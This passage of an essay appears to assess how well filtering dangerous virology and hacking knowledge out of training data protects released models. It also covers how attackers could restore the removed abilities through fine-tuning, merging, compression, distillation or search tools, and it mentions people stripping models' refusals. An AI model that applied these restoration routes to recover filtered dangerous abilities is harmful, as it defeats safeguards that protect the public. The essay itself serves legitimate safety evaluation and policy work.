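Thinking Machines is hopeful about filtering dangerous biology out of training data because much of the field consists of specific findings, such as which materials and conditions make a procedure work. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them, because they were found by experiment. But the company worries that a strong enough model could work out what the filter removed.

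Models can learn a surprising amount from very little information. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases in a few of the English documents OpenAI trained it on. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred facts from clues in their training data, and they list as an open problem whether models could develop dangerous abilities from data that a filter approves.

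Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence that a filtered model can apply part of what it learns from permitted data to the forbidden subject. They fine-tuned a filtered protein model on experimental results for non-viral proteins only. On one set of tests, this closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. On another set, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, it closed 33%. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed ahead, so filtering still made a difference.

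"Deep Ignorance" can't settle the question for today's chatbots, because its models weren't trained to follow instructions or to reason through long problems. Troubleshooting seems to be the skill a strong reasoning model is most likely to recover, because working out why a batch of cells died takes much the same thinking whether or not the virus is dangerous. A developer could hardly remove all the harmless examples without making the model useless to biologists.

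Search tools could restore specific facts more directly. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model would add little if an attacker could easily find the same information online. That argument is good when the attacker is a trained virologist, but a novice may not know what to search for or how to read the results. A model that could find and explain the right papers might still help a novice a great deal.

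A filtered model would probably be worse than an unfiltered one at finding dangerous information with search tools, just as a layperson searches the scientific literature less well than an expert. Casper and colleagues found this plausible but knew of no direct test in large models. It therefore remains uncertain how much filtering protects against people with search tools, which most serious users now have.

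### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

A developer can leave most advanced virology out of the training data because it appears in a fairly small, recognisable set of documents and few users need it. Hacking skill overlaps much more with ordinary programming. Finding a security flaw, like finding any other bug, requires reading code closely and noticing where it could do something the programmer didn't intend. Building an exploit is more specialised, but it still mostly involves writing code, running it and fixing what fails.

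A developer could filter hacking manuals and published exploits from the training data, but removing source code, bug reports and explanations of how computer memory works would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive security as their example of abilities so intertwined that filtering may not separate them.

Filtering the main training data would also miss skills that a model acquires later. GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability, for example, came from further training in simulated workspaces.

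Roland and colleagues removed some cybersecurity knowledge by deleting a module, judging by how much worse the model became at predicting text on the subject. But a model that writes poorly about security could still be good at finding flaws in code. Anthropic concedes that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

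Even if developers could remove a model's hacking ability, doing so would hurt the people who maintain software, who need models that can find flaws. It would be better to target the ability to build exploits, which mostly helps attackers. Developers can at least avoid deliberately training for it. Thinking Machines observes that the field often treats hacking tests as one more benchmark to improve on, and that some researchers celebrate the gains. Developers could easily stop doing this, but a very good programming model would probably still be fairly good at hacking.

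### What a developer would have to show

Casper and colleagues' list of open problems shares several authors with "Deep Ignorance", so it doesn't come from opponents of filtering. The list implies a demanding standard for any developer that wants to publish a powerful model on the grounds that it lacks dangerous abilities.

The developer would have to disclose what it removed and show that the filter worked in every language and format in the training data. A filter that works well on English text could miss a paper in Russian or a labelled diagram. Such mistakes are expensive because they may not show up until the end of a long training run, when the only remedy may be to start again.

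The developer would also have to attack its own model by fine-tuning it on good data about the missing subject, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Fine-tuning alone wouldn't be enough, because a safeguard that survives one kind of modification can fail against another. Attackers can also merge the model with a different one, compress it, delete parts of it or train it on a stronger model's answers. Outside researchers should repeat these attacks, because defences seem to last much longer when their inventors do the testing.

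The developer should then give the filtered model search tools and relevant papers, and compare it with an unfiltered version on realistic tasks. If the two did about equally well, the filter would offer little protection in practice, even if the model scored low without them.

Finally, the developer would have to estimate the resources an attacker would need to restore the ability, including data and expertise. Counting fine-tuning steps isn't enough, because each step costs so little. Casper and colleagues aren't sure anyone can make a model resistant enough to be a real barrier to misuse.

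The number of people with a reason to restore a removed ability may matter as much as the cost of doing so, since any of them could share the result. Many people remove models' refusals because ordinary users find them annoying. Far fewer would miss advanced virology, so a filtered model might stay filtered for much longer. But virologists would have good reason to teach it their subject, and might publish the improved version without meaning any harm.

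Filtering is still worth doing, and Greenblatt's guess that it could cut the biological risk by a factor of two or three seems reasonable. That reduction could justify releasing a model whose benefits already nearly outweigh its risks, but not one that, without filtering, could coach an amateur through making a pandemic virus, because someone might restore the missing knowledge for the price of a few textbooks.
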